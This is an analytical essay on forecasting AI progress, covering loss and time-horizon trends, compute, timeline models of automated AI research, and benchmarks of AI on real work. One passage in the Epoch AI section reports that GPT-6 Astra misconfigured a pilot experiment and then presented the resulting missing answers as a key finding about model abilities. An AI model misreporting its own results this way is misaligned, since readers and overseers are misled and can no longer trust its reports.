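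In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the earlier one, so a forecaster has to decide which line to extend.

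The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the kink may simply reflect OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the backlog of improvements and then used computing power it already had, so the steep line should flatten when the backlog runs out. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, only that any more dramatic explanation has to be more convincing than this one. That seems right, because one company's record over less than a year isn't enough to distinguish a backlog from a lasting change of pace.

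There are also doubts about the measurement. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI admits there isn't much of it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that nobody corrected for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which would change the average per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, which the blog's author doubts but doesn't rule out. Data from Anthropic may help. In December, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time.

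The larger problem is that ability can improve while loss barely changes. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while their score on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that, at the same loss, reasoning models that anyone can download improve at 52% of the pace of the best such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

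A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped. A falling one is probably good evidence that new abilities are coming, since better pretraining gives later training more to work with, but it doesn't show which abilities will appear or when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss also has a floor, because text is never fully predictable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown position of that floor among the challenges of using loss as a limit.

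### Does a trend need a cause?

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still decline to extrapolate from them. A trend lasts only as long as its causes do. Von Foerster's population curve matched the past and then failed, because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Anyone who had asked why population growth was accelerating would have known what to watch. On this view, anyone who projects a month-long time horizon for 2027 should explain what will produce it.

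METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because there has been no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and METR points out that small differences in the early data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. So the data give no reason to expect the trend to level off soon, and they don't show where it would.

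Some people expect the trend line to bend upwards. They reason that once an AI has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks that take several weeks, it should be able to handle tasks that take several months (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). This is a possible causal explanation, but it is untested, and long tasks may also require skills that short ones don't, such as learning on the job.

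A trend can still be useful for forecasting without a full explanation of its causes. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and the models released during the rest of that year kept up with it. Simply extending the trend would have produced better forecasts than refusing to extrapolate without a theory. Longer forecasts need more justification. Extending a six-year trend by one year requires little more than the absence of a known obstacle, but extending it by ten years requires reasons to think its causes will last that long.

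### Computing power, algorithms and reinforcement learning

The best-documented cause is computing power. Epoch AI reports that the amount used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 because companies use more chips, better chips and longer training runs. That is a doubling every 157 days, which falls between METR's two main doubling times for the time horizon, 131 and 197 days. If computing power were the only cause, and its annual growth fell from 5 times to 2.2 times, the time horizon would take twice as long to double. Moving from 16 hours to a month would then take about 885 days, instead of the 440 it would take at the rate since 2023.

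The match could be a coincidence, however. Spending, research staff and data have all grown at the same time, so the trend alone can't show which of them matters.

Money and electricity will eventually limit growth in computing power. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, or 150-fold in four years, so if a training run costs $500 million today, its equivalent in four years would cost $75 billion. The largest AI data centres already draw nearly a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use. Epoch nonetheless expects these trends to continue through 2030. If they do, they support a forecast for 2028 much better than one for 2036.

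Better algorithms and data let companies do more with the same computing power. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years. That is nearly a doubling each year, well short of the fivefold annual growth in computing power.

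The experiment may understate the effect of model design, because it used little computing power and many improvements help only in large training runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design gives a gain of 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in one 100,000 times larger. Where improvements depend on scale in this way, some of the progress now credited to better algorithms would stop if companies stopped building bigger clusters.

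Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the acceleration since 2024, and it may have been a one-time gain. A new method can start with a tiny share of a company's computing power and grow very fast until the share is large. If reinforcement learning went from 1% to 50% of the computing power used for training, it would grow 50-fold without any growth in the total, which equals about two and a half years of growth at the usual rate. That jump can't be repeated, so from then on the method can expand only as fast as computing power in general.

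Individual companies' histories fit this idea fairly well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist split Epoch's index by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Because each company sped up once, at a different time, the pattern looks more like two adoptions of the same method than a self-reinforcing process. But both companies' progress stayed at the faster rate, which should have fallen back if the speed-up were a one-time gain that had already run out.

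Reasoning models also use more computing power each time they answer, and that expense could become a separate limit. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent gains probably don't depend on unsustainable increases in this computing power. A reader commenting on it suggested comparing how fast the cost of running the models doubles with how fast the time horizon doubles. If cost doubles faster, companies are paying a rising price for longer tasks, and adoption would suffer even if the trend in ability continued.

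METR assessed Anthropic from the inside and saw no clear bottleneck to progress in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to a summary by Globaia of the assessment, dated November 2026. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and may have missed some. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's judgement. The 12 months cover most of the 440 days that the faster extrapolation gives for reaching a month-long horizon, but much less of the period to 2036. Forecasts beyond those 12 months depend on whether AI begins to do the research that now comes from adding chips and people.

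## Models that predict when AI will automate its own research

If AI takes over AI research, advances in AI will increase the research effort that produces further advances. Several forecasters have tried to model this feedback loop, building on an older method that left it out.

### From the brain to benchmarks

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published the biological anchors model. It estimates how much computing it would take to train a machine comparable to the human brain, then projects how much computing developers will be able to afford and how far algorithmic progress will reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is when developers can afford enough computing to train such a machine. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

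Most later models measure the supply in the same unit, effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines growth in effective compute between two AI models as the factor by which developers would have needed to increase computing power to match the newer model with the older one's algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and its new algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

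Suppose a brain-based estimate implies that training an AI able to automate AI research would take a million times more effective compute than the largest training run so far. If the supply of effective compute grows tenfold a year, there will be enough in six years. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, it will take nine years. The method's main weakness is that nobody can check the estimate until such an AI has been built.

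Davidson's Full Takeoff Model still used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would require, but added AI that does part of the research. It originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the same model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project has since stopped basing its forecasts on the brain, because forecasters can now measure what AI systems do and extrapolate from that.

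### How the AI Futures Model works

The group first became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and then, within about a year, improves itself until it far surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their medians were later. They did not base the year solely on a model. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the timeline forecasts mainly explained their reasoning, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

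The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, replaced the calculations behind the scenario. It works roughly like this:

1. The authors project the leading company's computing power and research staff. Growth slows as chips, money, energy and recruits run short.
2. They choose a time horizon at which AI could replace the company's entire coding staff, and call such an AI an automated coder. Extrapolating METR's trend tells them how much effective compute that takes.
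3. As AI automates more of the coding, the company runs experiments sooner and finds better algorithms. These raise effective compute, which allows more automation.
4. AI also improves at "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once it matches the best human researcher at this too, it is a superhuman AI researcher, and the company no longer needs human ones.
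5. The simulation then continues without human researchers.

The authors run this many times with different parameter values. They take some values from data and call the rest intuitive guesses.

The outcome of the last step depends largely on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later one takes 70% as long as the last, as in the calculations behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 20% longer than the last, they take 26 years. That 20% increase is the new model's median for improvements in research taste alone, with no extra computing power or better coding. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, so the model can produce an intelligence explosion, but research taste alone does not sustain one in the median case.

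### Five forecasts in twenty months

Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their medians repeatedly. The milestone also changes partway down the table, and a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Early 2030s | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | Corrections to the model |
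| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Research speed-up and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December revision came mostly from changes to the model rather than from events. With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly higher milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five added years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The old calculation had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Projecting slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computing power that experiments use, and changing other parameters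 each added about a year.

The reasons for the April update were mostly empirical. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the 80% time horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one. No measurement required this second change, which rests on his judgement of what the measurements mean.

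By August the authors wanted to depend less on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolated the amount above 1:

uplift after t months = 1 + (present uplift − 1) × 2^(t/d)

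Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, with the amount above 1 doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The date moves to September 2027 if the present uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, and to spring 2030 if it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound.

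They also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo found it striking that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the three methods otherwise use the same model. The authors acknowledge that wanting to confirm their existing views may have biased their choices.

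In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's earliest, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

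The new date comes from several calculations. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the model runs that match the 1.7 gives a median of February 2027, but this figure deserves the least weight because it comes from a small, extreme group of runs in a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues were still looking for the cause of the failure when they published.

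### One parameter, twenty-one years

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a much smaller model. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has eight. It has two equations, which can be written as:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labour at f = 50% and 100 times as much at f = 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation spreads after that. With Kwa's range of values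 for v, raising f from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Although the model leaves out superhuman research taste and AI never automates quite everything, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Many sceptics expect it to stall. Kwa also took several assumptions from other timeline models and calls the parameter values educated guesses, so the two models' rough agreement early in 2026 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The smaller model is also hard to test on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

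Kwa's main criticism of the larger model concerns a parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and there isn't yet enough data to settle which value is right. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the doublings to get easier because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon, just as chess programs far surpass grandmasters without solving infinitely long puzzles. Another reader answered that a mouse could never do some things people do easily, however much time it had, and that people may be similarly limited compared with a future AI.

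A small change in a forecaster's beliefs about the parameter can move the median by many years. A forecaster might think the parameter has only two possible values, one giving 2028 and the other 2049. Putting 55% on the first value makes the median 2028, and putting 45% on it makes the median 2049. That shift of ten percentage points moves the median by 21 years but lowers the chance of an automated coder by 2030 only from 55% to 45%. In a debate it is therefore better to ask for the probability by a particular date than for a median. Lifland's distribution in December 2025 had a median in mid-2032, but its middle 80% ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

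### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. No measured work reached the highest level, full autonomy, but over 90% involved at least collaboration with AI.

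A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the rating, though the exact figures are unreliable because they come from a company's model rating its own contribution. The share also differs from the speed-up in research. If 26% of the work took no human time and the rest went no faster, researchers would get 1.35 times as much done.

People are bad at judging this speed-up. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial from early 2025 in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. A follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR (2026) considers that result too low, because developers who expected AI to help most were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. Staff surveys tend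 to overstate the speed-up. METR (2026) found that a survey Anthropic used in a risk report provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

Measuring the output of research avoids some of these difficulties. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not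 have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

These results show that Anthropic sped up, but it is much harder to establish whether AI was the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes the reasons for the 80% estimate. The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on the cause, but a sceptic can reasonably accept the doubling and suspend judgement on what caused it.

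Anthropic's own statements offer some corroboration. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company's private report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic had a reason to stay under two, because a doubling attributable to AI crosses a threshold in its safety policy, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

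### What could limit the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, which need computing power that AI programmers cannot produce by writing code. If a company's research is limited by how many experiments it can run, a thousand times more programming labour could still speed up its progress only a little.

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calculated how much AI must speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Growth in effective compute comes partly from chips and partly from algorithms. If the two contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total growth. Cotra used a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also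 become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the required speed-up rises to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

That match depends on the weight given to labour. Cotra assumed an exponent on labour of 0.5, but Kwa's model uses at most 0.35. At 0.35, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes 7 to 23 times as much labour, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. At 0.2, it takes 32 to 243 times as much. So if experiments matter as much as most of Kwa's range implies, either AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses, or it helps in ways that aren't counted as labour, such as choosing better experiments.

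More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Kwa tried to infer from code output how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working, and others at METR disagreed with the result. A commenter described using AI to test more product ideas at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often as before.

Research judgement may therefore be the main constraint, and there is little evidence on it. Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. Such tasks differ from choosing a research programme that will prove useful in two years. Kokotajlo also thinks AI may still be much worse than humans at learning on the job and from little data, but doubts that automating research requires either.

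Lifland argues that a company with almost unlimited AI labour would respond to a shortage of experiments by moving towards research that needs less computing power. METR found no clear bottleneck within the next 12 months, which also counts against an early halt. The simplest public test is whether the faster pace lasts. Human staff numbers grow at about their old rate, so if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at double speed.

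A feedback loop in AI research would first produce AI that is very good at AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But the AI Futures Project called its model's step from research ability to general ability very rough, and the data from Anthropic don't measure how well AI does an accountant's or a lawyer's job.

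## Tests of AI on real work

Researchers check whether AI models' test scores carry over to work employers would pay for by giving the models realistic assignments and having people in the field judge the results. They also study what changes once workers start using AI tools. In February 2026, the best success rates on three sets of assignments were 4%, 30% and 74%, so the results depend heavily on what each test asks for.

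### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI built its GDPval test from the work of 44 occupations. It started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP, chose occupations with a lot of digital work, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet while following World Health Organization standards. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) that the 44 occupations are under 5% of those in the American classification.

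The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the platform Upwork, at an average price of $600. One freelancer reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor.

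| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Web design, product art, video and similar | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
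| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Experts compare the result with a freelancer's | An AI checks the result against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored the 74%. Graders preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons, called 14% a tie, and preferred the professional's in the other 26%. With the same share of ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would have scored 57%, so GPT-5.2 Pro was already ahead of them on these tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored the 4%, which means its work was at least as good as the freelancer's on about one project in 25. Lund, Euyang and colleagues note in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that the best score was 2.5% when the index first appeared.

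Both scores come from models that are several generations old, but they show how much results can differ between two tests. The gap is not due to Claude being the weaker model. In another company's version of GDPval, which compares models with each other, Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than a version of GPT-5.2 that had scored 71% on OpenAI's original. Grading doesn't explain the gap either, since in both tests experts judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a person's.

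Task length can explain only part of the gap in scores. APEX-Agents tasks take people less than a third as long as GDPval tasks, yet the best score on them was less than half as high. In APEX-Agents the model has to find the right documents among many that belong to other clients and projects, while GDPval supplies only the files it needs. Task writers for APEX-Agents also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, which may have made them less like ordinary work.

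The freelance projects also require work that looks or sounds right, which models were bad at. The available software made this harder, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that the testers provided, and models had to use weaker substitutes. At first, models also had only an hour per project. The testers later allowed much more time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the time limit was not the main problem. A model with a professional's software might have done better.

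### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They had GPT-4 pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and turned 6,648 of these into 12,078 specific assignments. They gave each assignment to five of their 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated how a manager would see the answers on a scale from 1 to 9, giving more than 60,000 ratings in total.

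A rating of 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. Across all models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, 49.7% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9. Raising the standard for success from 7 to 9 therefore cuts the success rate by more than half.

These averages include many old and small models. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the spring of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, they will produce usable answers to most of the tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow.

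Success also depended little on how long a task takes a person. When a task was ten times longer, a 60% success rate fell to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope four times as steep in METR's data on software tasks, where the same increase in length would cut 60% to 34%. They suggest that the results differ because METR's tasks usually have one right answer and theirs often don't.

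Another possible reason is that the test left out much of what makes long tasks hard. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the models were told to answer in no more than 700 words. They did not have to open files, use a company's software or talk to anyone. An assignment may take a person two days mainly because they have to find the information.

Success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that time horizons are a poor measure for this kind of work. If a model's success rate rises from 60% to 66%, the tasks it completes 60% of the time become ten times longer. The study therefore reports that task length doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, while the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate, and the 2.7-month figure is best quoted together with the failure rate.

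The study's highest success rate, 69%, was in installation, maintenance and repair, and its lowest, 49.8%, was in law. But the study covered only tasks with a substantial written part, so the 69% doesn't measure AI's ability to do physical repairs, such as mending a boiler. Throughout the period studied, the best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

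### An organisation tests AI on its own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed that people try AI on tasks from their regular work, because they can spot inadequate results that an outside grader may miss. He suggested repeating the test as models improve. AI failed all of his own tasks, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI then expanded the experiment by giving six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, and had one attempt per task with no human help. Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

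*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But their work on every task would have needed revision or been unusable, because a report with a misleading conclusion can't be published even if its analysis is sound.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Readers would have had to inspect the experiment's set-up to notice that this finding was false.

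The result was the same for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the standard for employees.

The test may be unfair to AI because it judges first drafts. Employees normally get comments on a draft and a chance to improve it, and many of their first drafts would presumably fail too. The choice of tasks also hides some progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If testers keep removing tasks once AI can do them, the average score will stay low even as AI takes over more of the work.

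### What happens when programmers use AI

A model that can't finish a job alone may still make the person doing it faster. Programming offers the most evidence. In the best-known experiment, METR's randomised trial from early 2025, AI made developers 19% slower. The trial, which involved 16 people and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, is now mostly of historical interest. In METR's follow-up with newer tools, AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

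The first result still shows that a tool that writes working code can slow its user down. These developers had knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked, and the projects had high standards that nobody had fully written down. Time spent correcting the AI's code could cancel the time saved by using it.

More recent studies measure output instead of hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (code changes submitted for approval) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the extra changes were not simply bad code. But developers told to double their output can also split the same work into smaller pieces, so twice as many pull requests need not mean twice as much useful software.

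Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Both figures can be true if coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose coding is 36% of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but speeds up nothing else. The work then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, of the original time, so the same staff can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only 56% more. The true share of coding may be different, and some of the extra activity may have been of little use. Either way, a measure of how much code AI writes can greatly overstate how much more software people get.

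### Mathematics and the value of a check

AI does far better in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Linford's *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (2026) notes that in November 2026 Anthropic posted a proof by a Claude model that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. An OpenAI model had already proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked proof.

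Most professional mathematicians could not have produced these results. The results also disprove the old argument that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. They don't show how much of this ability carries over to work where answers are harder to check.

Researchers often write such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step. Checking a proof this way takes much less work than finding it. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to produce a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People already knew the theorem was true, but the example shows how quickly AI can now write long proofs in this form.

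An easy automated check helps in training, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded. It also helps when people use the model. If a model finds a correct proof in only 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct is 99.4%, and the checker will pick it out. An employer who asks for 100 marketing plans has no program to pick out a good one. At the 4% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a client would have to examine about 25 deliverables to find one worth accepting.

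The time needed to check AI's output can decide whether it is worth using for ordinary work. Suppose an AI gets an hour-long task right 60% of the time, and a worker checks each result and redoes the task if it is wrong. If the check takes 15 minutes, the average time per task is 15 + 0.4 × 60, or 39 minutes, but if it takes 45 minutes, the average is 69 minutes, longer than doing the task without AI. AI saves time only if the check takes less than 36 minutes. At a success rate of 90%, that limit rises to 54 minutes, so better models make AI worthwhile for work that takes longer to check.

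AI can do good work even when no program can mark the answer. Experts preferred its work on most GDPval tasks, and most of those tasks have no single right answer. AI can still fail when results are easy to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a way of training AI that matched a recent method by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain, even after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models could measure how well each idea worked but had trouble finding a good one.

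The mathematics results are therefore strong evidence about work where the problem is clear and a correct answer is easy to recognise. They should raise expectations for chip design or software with formal specifications more than for management. Ability varies even within technical work. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it set a record in the mathematics version of Epoch's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in the software engineering version, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

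### What would count as a fair test of "human-level"?

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI after using it. AGI here means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick acknowledges that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Forecasts about the economy therefore need tests of AI on those jobs.

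Testing an AI on each task in a job separately would not be enough to show that it can do the whole job. Lund and colleagues point out that a list of tasks leaves out judgement, trust, relationships and knowledge that workers can't fully put into words. Errors also add up. Suppose a job requires 20 tasks in a row and an AI does each one acceptably 97% of the time, the top of the range that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the AI does all 20 acceptably only 54% of the time. At 88%, the bottom of the range, that falls to 8%. People often notice and fix their own mistakes, so a fair test would let the AI do the same.

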